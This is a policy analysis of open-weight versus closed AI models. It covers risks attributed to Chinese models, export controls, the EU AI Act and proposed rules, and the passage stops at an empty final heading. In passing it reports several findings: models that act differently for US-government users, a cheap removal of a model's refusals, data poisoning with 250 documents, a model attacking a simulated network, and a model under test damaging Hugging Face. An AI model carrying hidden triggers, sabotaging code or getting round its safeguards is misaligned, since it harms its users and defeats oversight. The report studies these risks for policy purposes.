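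Holding the weights does help somewhat. CrowdStrike could test R1 without the filters on DeepSeek's own service, so it could conclude that R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong, which happened 45% of the time, came from the model itself. Downloaded weights also stay the same, so a company that tests a model in March is still using that model in June. The developer of a hosted model could change it overnight or treat one customer differently from the rest. Hidden behaviour, a harm that comes from a model's origin, is therefore probably worse in a closed Chinese model than in an open one, although open weights don't make it easy to detect.

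Openness does make such behaviour harder to trace, because anyone can build a new product on a published model. Composer 2 carries an American company's name. Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0, which received some government funding, is built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The new product may also retain the original model's behaviour. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an American model, Llama, on R1's answers, and it often showed even stronger political effects than R1 did.

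#### Dependence

The committees' larger worry is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees also say that state funds help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

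The irreversibility of open release protects customers here, because Alibaba can't switch off the copies of Qwen that Airbnb is running. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June. Beijing could still cut off the supply of new models, and the old ones would then gradually fall behind. DoorDash estimates that its hardest replacement would take six months, which suggests that a well-prepared company could cope. Companies that don't know which models their suppliers use would have more trouble.

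Dependence is thus another harm from a model's Chinese origin that openness reduces for each customer. But openness may also increase the number of customers, because fewer companies would have adopted Chinese models if they had needed an account with a Chinese supplier. The country's overall dependence could therefore rise or fall.

### The case for restrictions

The committees' best argument is that by the time anyone proves sabotage, Chinese models will already be widely used. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think AI models could be harder to remove, since people can rename them and build them into other products.

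The risk also depends on whether a government has both the motive and the legal power to influence a developer. China's government can pressure a developer in Beijing in ways it can't pressure one in California, and Chinese law already requires AI services to respect "core socialist values". Since testing can't rule out a hidden trigger, a customer has to rely partly on trust in the developer. In a letter to Airbnb quoted in IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*, the committees said that companies adopting these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state".

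Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, adds a reason not to leave the decision to the companies, arguing that companies and utilities will neglect security to cut their initial costs (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). That is plausible when other people would suffer most of the damage. If an attack stops a water company's pumps, the company loses some revenue but a whole town loses its water.

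Uren calls the committees' account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy". He points out that any AI system, wherever it comes from, may have security problems that are hard to detect, and that organisations should plan for this. He found it reassuring that DoorDash already does. He is right about the technology, but a Chinese developer may be more likely than an American one to hide something on Beijing's behalf. The strongest support for his objection is that the public evidence contains no example of deliberate sabotage.

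How much precaution makes sense depends on what the model is used for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a Chinese model contains a harmful trigger and that someone uses it. The damage would be 1,000 units at a water company and 10 at a delivery company, and switching to another model would cost either company 2 units. Switching is well worth it for the water company, which would avoid an expected loss of 10 units, but not for the delivery company, which would avoid an expected loss of only 0.1.

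The committees' proposals partly follow this logic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they would keep Chinese models out of government systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and would stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The proposals don't appear to forbid Airbnb to use Qwen. The weakest part is the ban on contract work, if it would cover a contractor that uses a Chinese model to summarise public documents as well as one that handles defence secrets.

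### What a ban would change

A general ban on American use of Chinese open-weight models would restrict much more than the committees propose, but most of the dangers would remain.

| Danger | Verdict | Effect of a general ban |
|---|---|---|
| China builds stronger models | Origin harm | Almost none |
| China's army adapts American weights | Harm increased by openness, small at present | None |
| Chinese companies distil American closed models | Origin harm, through closed services | Little, unless it makes copying less profitable |
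| Criminals use the published copies | Harm increased by openness if the developer's service has strict safeguards | Almost none |
| American data reaches China | Origin harm, reduced by openness | Could increase it if Chinese services stayed legal |
| Chinese models are insecure or have hidden behaviour | Origin harm, partly reduced by openness | Reduces it, but also removes models that test well |
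| American companies depend on Chinese models | Origin harm, with mixed effects from openness | Reduces it, at the cost of an abrupt switch |

The committees cite criminal misuse to support restrictions. They point to a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also cite an estimate that cutting GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6% cost about $4,400. These are good reasons to worry about capable open models, whoever makes them. But Amodei's objection applies here, since forbidding DoorDash to use DeepSeek wouldn't have protected the banks.

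A ban also wouldn't take much money from Chinese developers, at least in the cases the committees studied, since Airbnb and DoorDash hadn't paid them anything. It might reduce Chinese influence over technical standards and the political assumptions built into software, which Rogin and Frankel cite as a concern in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. But that influence is worldwide, and other countries would go on using the models. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, told Rogin and Frankel that the United States has to compete in open models instead. Uren agrees. He criticises the committees' account of the risks but calls one of their ideas "great". He wants the government to help start an American open-weight industry, because companies will otherwise keep choosing Chinese models.

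Enforcement would also be difficult. NTIA noted in 2024 that a country that bans open weights has to stop its citizens from reaching foreign websites that host them. The committees found that existing use is hard to track, and a ban would give companies a reason to hide it.

The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House prefers to ban specific models. This would spare models that test well, but the list would quickly go out of date because Chinese laboratories publish new models every few months and other companies rename them. Restrictions on particular uses, such as controlling a water company's pumps, would last longer. These restrictions should also cover closed Chinese services, which can send data abroad and change without notice.

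## What existing rules treat as the source of harm

Anyone who writes a rule for AI models has to assume something about where the danger comes from, and officials don't always state the assumption. Four questions help to bring it out:

1. What triggers the rule? It might be what a model can do, how much computing went into it, who made it or who uses it.
2. Whom does it exempt? If downloads are exempt, officials may have thought that openness added little harm, or that its benefits were worth more.
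3. What does it demand? A licence to send weights abroad may keep them from thieves, but it doesn't stop a criminal who pays for the service.
4. Which of the four verdicts would justify that combination?

A rule that covers only open weights, for instance, makes sense if closed services reliably stop the attackers it is meant for.

A rule may be justified even when what it covers doesn't closely match what causes harm. Officials can bind only the companies within their jurisdiction, sometimes have to apply an old law to a new problem, and may knowingly accept some harm to keep a benefit.

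### The American Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs most American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As a rough guide, for a language model

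training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. The threshold was more than 4,000 times higher. The Bureau intended to refuse most applications. It made exceptions for recipients based in 18 favoured places, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, if they protected the weights well enough.

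The Bureau justified the control by arguing that anyone who holds the weights can copy them, send them anywhere and more easily remove safeguards. It added that a terrorist organisation that got them even once might keep the model's abilities permanently. People usually make these arguments against publishing weights, yet the rule exempted every published model. A Brazilian bank would have needed a licence to receive a copy of an advanced closed model, and the Bureau would probably have refused it. If the developer had published the same weights, both the bank and a terrorist organisation could have downloaded them without a licence.

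The Bureau defended the exemption on the grounds that, as of January 2025, no open model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It concluded that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Those it said benefited included small groups researching AI safety or defences against cyberattacks, and small companies building translation tools. It also promised to keep monitoring the risks, as NTIA had recommended.

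The Bureau in effect treated the loss of weights as a harm that openness increases, but judged it too small to justify restricting the open models of the day. That was reasonable in 2025, but the lack of an upper limit on the exemption was a weakness. The Bureau could have exempted published models only up to some level of ability. This limit would have made no difference at first but would have applied automatically once open models became more dangerous. In its favour, the exemption followed the Bureau's general practice on published material, and officials could have amended it.

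A second exemption covered closed models weaker than the most powerful open one. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a weaker model when a better one was free. Government experts would compare models by combining widely used benchmarks. The exemption avoided pointless paperwork, but it meant that any open release, including a Chinese one, could exempt American closed models from control. If officials had used Raschka's index in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have exempted every closed model that scored below 337, including any with an ordinary overall score but unusually strong virology capabilities.

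The rule placed no new limits on access to closed models through apps or other online services. Just Security explains that this leaves a gap because an adversary can get useful answers without the weights, though having them would also let it modify the model or run it without restrictions. A group like GTG-1002 could have kept using Claude under the rule.

The rule could reduce the expected harm from a closed model by making theft less likely. But it let the developer give up all of that protection by publishing the weights.

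Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. More than a year later, The National Law Review noted that the text was still in the regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The department formally rescinded the original rule only through an interim rule released on 16 November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

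The new rule is based on a different theory of harm. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The requirement depends on who gets the computing power, which fits the fear that a rival state will build stronger models. The main exception also fits that fear, because it covers data centres that provide the power only for ranking or recommending products and content, which is unlikely to help anyone train a leading model.

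### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls that resemble the Diffusion Rule. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the draft would require a licence to export the weights and private technology behind a large model that crosses any of three thresholds: 10^26 training operations, two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten.

Reports disagree on how training data affects whether China's planned export controls cover an AI model. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the controls as applying to models that cross a threshold and were also trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or the public. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* presents such data as a separate reason for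 control. If a model must meet both conditions, a developer might avoid the controls by leaving that data out of training.

The threshold of two trillion weights makes up for a weakness in counting operations. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, and that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25. Many Chinese developers build models that use only a small part of their weights for each token, which saves computing. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for instance, indicates 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active at a time. The number of tokens needed to reach the threshold would be

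10^26 / (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion

If all 2.4 trillion weights were active for every token, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the operations threshold. A rule that counts only operations can therefore miss a very large and capable model. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already exceed two trillion weights, but a developer could also avoid a threshold set at that size by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

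The Diffusion Rule had a similar problem with modified models. It exempted a modified version of a published model, even one the company kept private, if the added training stayed within a limit. That limit was at least 2 × 10^25 operations, about the size of the biggest Chinese training runs.

The top-ten threshold is the hardest to interpret. The draft names no ranking body, and a model could qualify on a single measure such as training efficiency or number of requests worldwide. A popular but fairly weak model might therefore need a licence. None of the three thresholds directly measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or attack a network.

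China's Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state groups. But the draft lacks the strict conditions on open releases and the safeguards for services used abroad that one would expect if that were the main purpose. Foreign customers could keep using covered models through apps and websites without a licence, and the controls would not cover weights that are already public. The Straits Times reports that exports of open-source AI would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. Alex Colville, an analyst quoted by Shivam, says it is unclear what this promise means in practice.

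So a foreign gang could probably get what it needs from a Chinese model either way. The draft makes much more sense as a way to keep China from losing valuable technology to foreign competitors. It covers unpublished source code and training methods, and a temporary registration system already applies to deals that put Chinese technology under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects this to Beijing's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, a startup founded in China. Putting a covered model on servers abroad would also count as an export, although a Chinese company using its own servers might get an automatic licence.

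None of the four verdicts describes that worry, because China loses when a competitor acquires the asset, even if no one uses the model to do damage. ChinaTalk quotes Xi Jinping saying in 2020 that protecting intellectual property is part of national security. The ministry's concern about misuse may still be sincere.

The best security argument for the draft is that even an automatic licence makes a developer file something before publishing the weights. That could give officials a record and perhaps a last chance to object, if somebody reads the filing before the licence is issued. Exempting services is also defensible when the developer watches its customers and can cut them off. The exemption is harder to defend for Moonshot's service, since K3's own safeguards didn't stop the model from attacking a simulated network.

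The registration requirement took effect at once, while the licensing rules were open for comment until 15 November. Beijing may have issued a final catalogue since then. While the rules remain in draft, the exemption for public weights gives developers a reason to publish early. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 4 November, though the release may have been unrelated to the draft.

### The EU AI Act and the American state laws

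The EU AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Article 53 requires every provider to document its model for regulators, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if their weights are public and their licence lets people freely use, change and share them. Article 54 also excuses their foreign providers from appointing a representative in the EU.

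A model loses this relief if it poses "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties apply to open and closed models alike.

Losing the relief mostly means more paperwork. The duties that bear on national security are in Article 55 and depend on how powerful the model is, so the Act treats the danger as coming mainly from capability. Its preamble adds that the risk can depend on how a provider releases a model and how easily people can remove its safeguards. A provider that plans to publish weights should therefore reach a different risk assessment from one that plans a filtered service, even for the same model.

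This arrangement fits the evidence on biological weapons fairly well. If a model can significantly help an amateur make such a weapon, the Act can require strict safeguards on a closed service and more caution before the model's weights are released, without a separate rule for open weights. The Act also places light duties on less capable open models, which makes sense if they add little harm.

The compute threshold is a weak point. The largest Chinese training runs use about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the same model could be presumed risky in the EU, where the threshold is 10^25, but be too small for a rule that sets it at 10^26. A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, with less training. A biological design tool with 3 billion weights would have to train on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, and such a specialised tool probably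 wouldn't count as general-purpose anyway.

The Act partly allows for this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its abilities and its number of users. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The count of operations is therefore a starting point, which is the best defence of using it. A developer can estimate the count before training begins, when there is no model to test.

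Some of Article 55's duties lose much of their force once the weights are public. A developer that runs its model as a closed service may notice an attack in its own records, but if users download the model, the developer may learn of an attack from news reports. Protecting published weights against theft is pointless. According to the preamble, compliance may become harder after an open release, and early notice is especially important for such models. In practice, most of what Article 55 can achieve for an open model has to happen before publication.

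Laws in California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds by compute or revenue. ChinaTalk notes that California's law, SB 53, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. None of these thresholds depends on whether the weights are public, so the state laws also treat the danger as coming mainly from capability.

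Revenue measures what a company can afford, so it is a sensible way to decide who should pay for audits and reports, but it is a poor measure of danger. A startup that gives away a powerful model might have almost no revenue. Compute is a better but imperfect guide. LawAI, commenting on a draft report for California, defends compute as a first filter for deciding which models a law covers and recommends adding capability tests. LawAI also suggests judging a definition by how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how well it adapts. Compute is a clear criterion, but Qwen's design shows why it doesn't always track risk.

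California's law requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from using their models internally, a danger that a rule about releases would miss. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

Congress may leave the stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would override only state AI laws less strict than the bill itself.

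### The Commerce Department's letters

In June 2026, an order sent as an unpublished letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National Law Review reports that the Commerce Department sent the letter on 12 June, days after the models' release, and reportedly relied in part on controls meant to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence. The licence requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Shivam writes that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

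The trigger was therefore the combination of two named models and the user's nationality. Both models were closed, so openness can't have been the concern. The legal basis suggests that officials feared a foreign state would use the models through Anthropic's service, which this report classes as a capability harm.

Nationality is a poor test of which users justify that fear. The letter would have stopped a hospital in Britain from using Fable 5, but not an American criminal. Honest foreigners are the easiest to exclude, since a foreign intelligence service could try to hide where its requests came from, as the Chinese companies that distil American models do through resellers.

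The first letter also treated Mythos 5 and Fable 5 alike, although Fable 5 has filters that make it much less useful to an attacker. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

The government's later decisions fit the danger better. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. By then access depended more on how well the service was protected and who had been vetted, which suits a harm that comes from capability when safeguards work.

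The strongest argument for the first letter is speed. If officials thought the models might give a foreign military a serious advantage, they had no time to write a detailed rule, but they could have a closed service switched off while they learned more. If they were wrong, they could correct the error. Fable 5's users lost access for 19 days.

That reversibility also has drawbacks. President Macron warned at the G7 summit that an American ability to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI companies too. Customers who fear another letter may move to open Chinese models, which no American official can withdraw. Some of those models have much weaker safeguards than Fable 5, so a broad restriction on a well-protected closed service could increase the use of less protected models.

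The Commerce Department published neither letter in the Federal Register, where American agencies announce their rules, so outsiders have to infer what it saw as the source of harm from press reports and from what it did next.

### The American testing framework

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), the order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Developers could then voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was strong enough to be covered. The resulting government review could last up to 30 days, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

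The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but critics doubt that the scheme is really voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) notes that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June at the government's request, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but OpenAI confirmed the request in its announcement.

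Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August and kept it private. A high level of cyber ability triggers it, so it treats capability as the source of harm. The reported exemption for open models is hard to reconcile with that.

The reports leave unclear whether the exemption covers all open-weight models or only those from Chinese developers. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* first describes an exemption for Chinese developers' open models, but later refers to open-weight models in general. Axios likewise reported that the framework leaves out open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be exempt either way. Amazon's Ergo would be exempt only if the exemption covers all open-weight models; otherwise, the government could still ask to review it before release.

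The narrower exemption would mostly reflect the limits of American power, since a voluntary American scheme can't make Moonshot submit a model. The broader one would exempt American developers who could easily take part. It would also remove the review where it is most useful, because a developer can't withdraw an open model if a danger is discovered later.

The broader exemption has a reasonable defence. Open models usually reach a given cyber ability several months after closed ones, so reviewers may already have seen that ability in a closed model. CAISI can also test open weights after release without the developer's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2. If only American open models faced a 30-day review, Chinese developers could publish first and win customers. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, according to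 The Straits Times.

This defence fails if an open model is the first to acquire a dangerous skill, as does NTIA's plan to watch closed models for early warning. Even if open models trail closed ones as usual, a review of another developer's closed model doesn't show how much fine-tuning would add to the open one. Inviting American open developers to take part would close some of this gap. If the government worries about their competitive position, it could offer them a shorter review.

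The framework also misses some harm from the closed models it does cover. A review before release comes too late for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. Preventing such attacks would require rules on how developers run their tests.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covered. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have changed it since, because officials can revise a private document without announcing it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the most sensitive tests classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers would know whether they might be covered. That seems a fair compromise, because attackers would learn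 little from the threshold and the public could see whether open models were exempt.

None of these rules restricts a model because a foreign company made it, as the proposed ban on Chinese models would. The table shows which harm each rule fits best, regardless of the stated reason for it.

| Rule | Trigger | Published weights | Verdict that best fits its coverage | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
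| US Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Sending closed weights abroad, above 10^26 operations | Exempt | Harm increased by openness, judged small for the open models of 2025 | A developer could avoid the licence by publishing |
| China's draft catalogue | Exporting a model above any of three thresholds | Existing ones exempt, easier licences promised for new ones | None of the four: it mainly protects Chinese technology | Misuse is the stated worry, but services and open releases face few limits |
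| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Same main duties as closed models | Capability harm, with openness affecting the risk assessment | Compute can miss small or distilled models |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Compute or revenue | No separate trigger | Capability harm | Revenue says little about danger |
| Commerce Department letters | Two named closed models and the user's nationality | Not covered | Capability harm involving foreign states | Excludes honest foreigners but not American criminals |
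| US testing framework | Leading cyber ability | Reportedly exempt, at least for Chinese models | Capability harm | Skips the releases that nobody can undo |

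## Drafting a rule that fits the harm

Once officials have a verdict on each claim of harm, they can decide which models a rule should cover and what it should require.

| Verdict | What triggers the rule | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Capability harm | Tested ability, whether the weights are open or closed | Working safeguards on services, security against theft, defences outside the model |
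| Harm increased by openness | The same | The same, plus duties before publication, such as worst-case fine-tuning tests or staged release |
| Harm that requires openness | The same ability, combined with a plan to publish | A limit on publication |
| Origin harm | Who controls the supplier, and what the customer uses the model for | Conditions on procurement, suppliers or hosting |

A capability harm gives no reason to treat downloads differently from services, but the rule written in response can change whether the harm still counts as one. Suppose a gang gets almost the same help from a badly protected service as from a download, so that H0 is 10, Hc is 15.8 and Ho is 16. This is a capability harm, so officials require every service to filter and monitor, which lowers Hc to 12. Openness now accounts for 4 of the 6 units of added harm, up from 0.2, and the gang will probably switch to downloads.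 Officials should therefore base the rule on the verdict they expect once services comply.

When openness increases a harm, the extra duties have to apply before publication because the developer can do little afterwards. The rule must also specify what happens if a worst-case test like OpenAI's gives a bad result, because the test protects nobody if the developer may publish anyway.

No claim about biological weapons, cyberattacks or China was rated "requires openness". The closest case was an amateur using a model at Anthropic's CB-1 level whose closed service has a strict filter. A limit on publishing weights should cover roughly that case, and it should expire unless officials renew it, because an equivalent open model may soon appear.

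### Choosing the trigger

Of the possible triggers for a rule, a model's tested ability tracks the danger most closely, provided the test measures the harm in question. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that DeepSeek's open R1 outscored Anthropic's closed Opus 4 on combined benchmarks in July 2025, although Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk. They acknowledge that the benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so the comparison can't show which model was more dangerous. A rule triggered by an overall benchmark score would have the same problem.

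A test's result also depends on how hard the testers try. If a rule covered models that can do hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, GPT-5.3 Codex would be exempt when tested with the standard token limit but covered with the larger limit that Lyptus also tried. The rule therefore has to specify the token limit, the tools and the amount of fine-tuning used in the test.

The threshold should differ from one harm to another. Let p be the probability, given the test results, that publishing a model would cause extra harm D compared with offering it as a service, and let B be what users lose if it stays closed. Keeping it closed is worthwhile if

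p × D > B, or p > B / D

If B is 20 and D is 1,000, a 2% chance is enough. If D is only 40, the chance has to exceed 50%. The same uncertain result could justify holding back a model that might help start a pandemic, but not one that might improve scam emails.

A threshold based on computing power is easier to apply early. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered computing power a reasonable proxy for performance in the Diffusion Rule, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. But such a threshold misses distilled models and small biological design tools, and it can cover a model that used a lot of computing power without learning anything dangerous. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the Bureau's count also included fine-tuning. Under a count like that, a company could take a model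 trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, add 2 × 10^24 to improve its legal translation, and exceed a threshold of 10^26.

The number of parameters, or weights, is easier to check than computing power, because anyone with the file can count them, while outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's report of how much computing was used. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times the size of others, so size does separate very different models. But they call it an imperfect measure of ability or risk, and it misses the same small design tools that computing power misses.

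Revenue should decide only who pays for testing, because it reveals so little about danger.

A rule based on a model's country of origin suits only the harms that come from its origin, and even for those, origin is hard to define. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION are national projects built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. *Responsibility follows control*, a dri.es post in favour of open weights, argues that digital sovereignty depends on who controls software, not where it comes from. Control is a better basis for a supplier rule too, although anyone who controls a copy of Qwen still has a model whose training data Alibaba chose.

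For misuse, the most workable design follows LawAI's suggestion to use computing power as a first filter, then test the ability of the models it flags. The test results determine the developer's duties. If the filter flags a model by mistake, the model must be tested, but its developer keeps the right to publish it.

### Reworking a ban on Chinese models

Take the rule "no US company may use open-weight models from China". It is close to what American officials were considering in July 2026. It would wrongly cover:

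- Airbnb, which runs Qwen on American servers to answer guests' questions
- Hugging Face, which needed a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in
- CrowdStrike, which had to run DeepSeek-R1 to discover that it wrote insecure code
- a shop that uses a small Chinese model to translate product descriptions

It would miss:

- criminals, and everyone outside the United States
- a town that runs its own water system, because the town isn't a company
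- closed Chinese services, which can send customers' data to China
- American and European open models with the same dangerous abilities

Other cases depend on what "from China" means. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) notes that Hugging Face used a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed. The Manhattan Institute reports that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models. If the ban covers everything descended from a Chinese model, companies may break it without knowing, but if it doesn't, a developer can escape it by changing the model slightly and renaming it.

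Brookings says people who want to restrict Chinese models cite national security with little or no evidence. That claim is too strong, given what CAISI and CrowdStrike found, but splitting the ban into separate rules would make its supporters produce evidence for each one.

#### A rule for biological misuse

Here the actor is an amateur anywhere in the world, and a model's nationality makes no difference. A first draft might read:

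> A developer may not publish a covered model's weights, or offer the model to the public as a service, until an approved laboratory has tested that form of release. The laboratory must measure how much the model helps a person with an undergraduate science degree make a known pathogen. It must test weights after removing the model's refusals and fine-tuning it for the task, and test a service with its safeguards on, using disguised requests. The developer may not release the model in a form that gives significant help. A model is covered if its training used more than 10^25 operations or a substantial amount of data on viruses that infect people.

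This rule applies one standard to hosted services and downloadable weights. A model at the CB-1 level might pass as a strictly filtered service but fail as a download, while a weaker model would pass as either. Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would face the same test, and Airbnb could keep using Qwen.

The last sentence of the draft covers small biological design tools. Testing those with a beginner would make little sense, so they need a second test with a specialist as the user. "Publish" should mean making the weights available to the public, whatever the licence says. According to WilmerHale, whether an open-weight model counted as published under the Diffusion Rule could depend on its licence.

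"Significant" still needs a numerical definition. The best source would be a three-group laboratory trial that estimates H0, Hc and Ho. Such a trial is too slow to repeat for every release, but one large trial could show which quicker tests predict real success.

The draft can't stop Moonshot from publishing in Beijing. It needs another clause that bars companies in the country adopting the rule from distributing or hosting a model that has failed the test, including a foreign model that a government laboratory tested after publication.

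#### A rule for supplier risk

Here the danger is that a government in Beijing might use a developer to damage or spy on an American customer. The rule should therefore depend on the customer's work and on who can give the supplier orders:

> A government agency or an operator of critical infrastructure may not use an AI model to control physical equipment or handle confidential government data if a listed foreign government can direct any company that made the model or its base model, hosts it or supplies its updates. Suppliers must disclose the base model. For these uses, the agency or operator must also test whether the exact version it will run can be hijacked or writes insecure code, no matter who made the model.

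The rule covers open and closed models, as well as a town's own water system. It leaves out translation, customer support and security research.

Some evidence supports singling out government work. The Manhattan Institute cites a June 2026 finding by the consultancy Booz Allen that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The vulnerability score of one of them, Qwen3-Coder, rose by 130%. The fourth model didn't get worse, which supports testing models individually. But a test can miss the problem if it doesn't mention the customer that triggers it, so it is reasonable not to rely on tests alone for the most sensitive work.

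The duty to test applies to American models too because people outside the developer can sabotage a model. The Manhattan Institute cites research from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents planted a hidden weakness in a language model. Someone who puts such documents on the public internet might affect any model trained on them, in any country.

The draft mentions hosting and updates because a customer can depend on the supplier for much more than the weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's approach as giving away the weights and selling the technology around them, and compares it to Huawei's approach in telecoms. Operators should also have to show that they could replace the model within a fixed time.

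Finally, the government should publish its reasons for listing a supplier and allow appeals. According to National Law Review, in February 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk, and the president directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. A court suspended parts of the action a month later. A supplier rule with vague criteria could let the government punish companies for other reasons.

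### When a neutral rule weighs more on open developers

Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that a rule can apply to every developer and still burden open developers more, since they can't monitor their users or recall a model. For example, if a rule required developers to cut off abusive users within a day, a closed developer could comply by hiring more staff, but an open developer couldn't comply however many people it hired.

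California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have worked somewhat like this. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* explains that developers of the largest models would have had to either certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous abilities or take precautions to stop users from exploiting them. An open release probably couldn't meet the second requirement, so in practice open developers would have had only the first option.

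Even a duty that everyone can meet may take a larger share of open developers' revenue. A $2 million test, for example, would take 1% of revenue from a closed developer that earns $200 million and half from an open one that earns $4 million. Brookings warns that rules of this kind would favour closed companies at home and let other countries lead in open models. The dri.es post raises the related worry that restrictions might mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories.

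The reply is that if a closed developer can withdraw a model that turns out to help people make pathogens and an open developer can't, the inability that makes the rule harder for the open developer to meet also makes its release more dangerous. Exempting open developers from a duty because they can't perform it leaves the public exposed to the harm the duty was meant to prevent.

This reply is only as strong as the evidence that the duty reduces the harm. Monitoring seems likely to stop some amateurs who need weeks of laboratory help, so it is fair to ask open developers what they will do instead. Monitoring does little against a state with its own model, so requiring it against that threat would burden open developers and add almost no safety.

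Officials can avoid some of the unfairness by specifying a result and letting developers choose the method. A rule that requires developers to operate a filter rules out open weights. If the rule instead requires them to show that a model gives an amateur no significant help, an open developer can comply by leaving dangerous material out of training, provided the model then passes a worst-case test. The government could also pay for small developers' tests, which would remove the $2 million problem without exempting anyone from the standard.

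### Where a government can act

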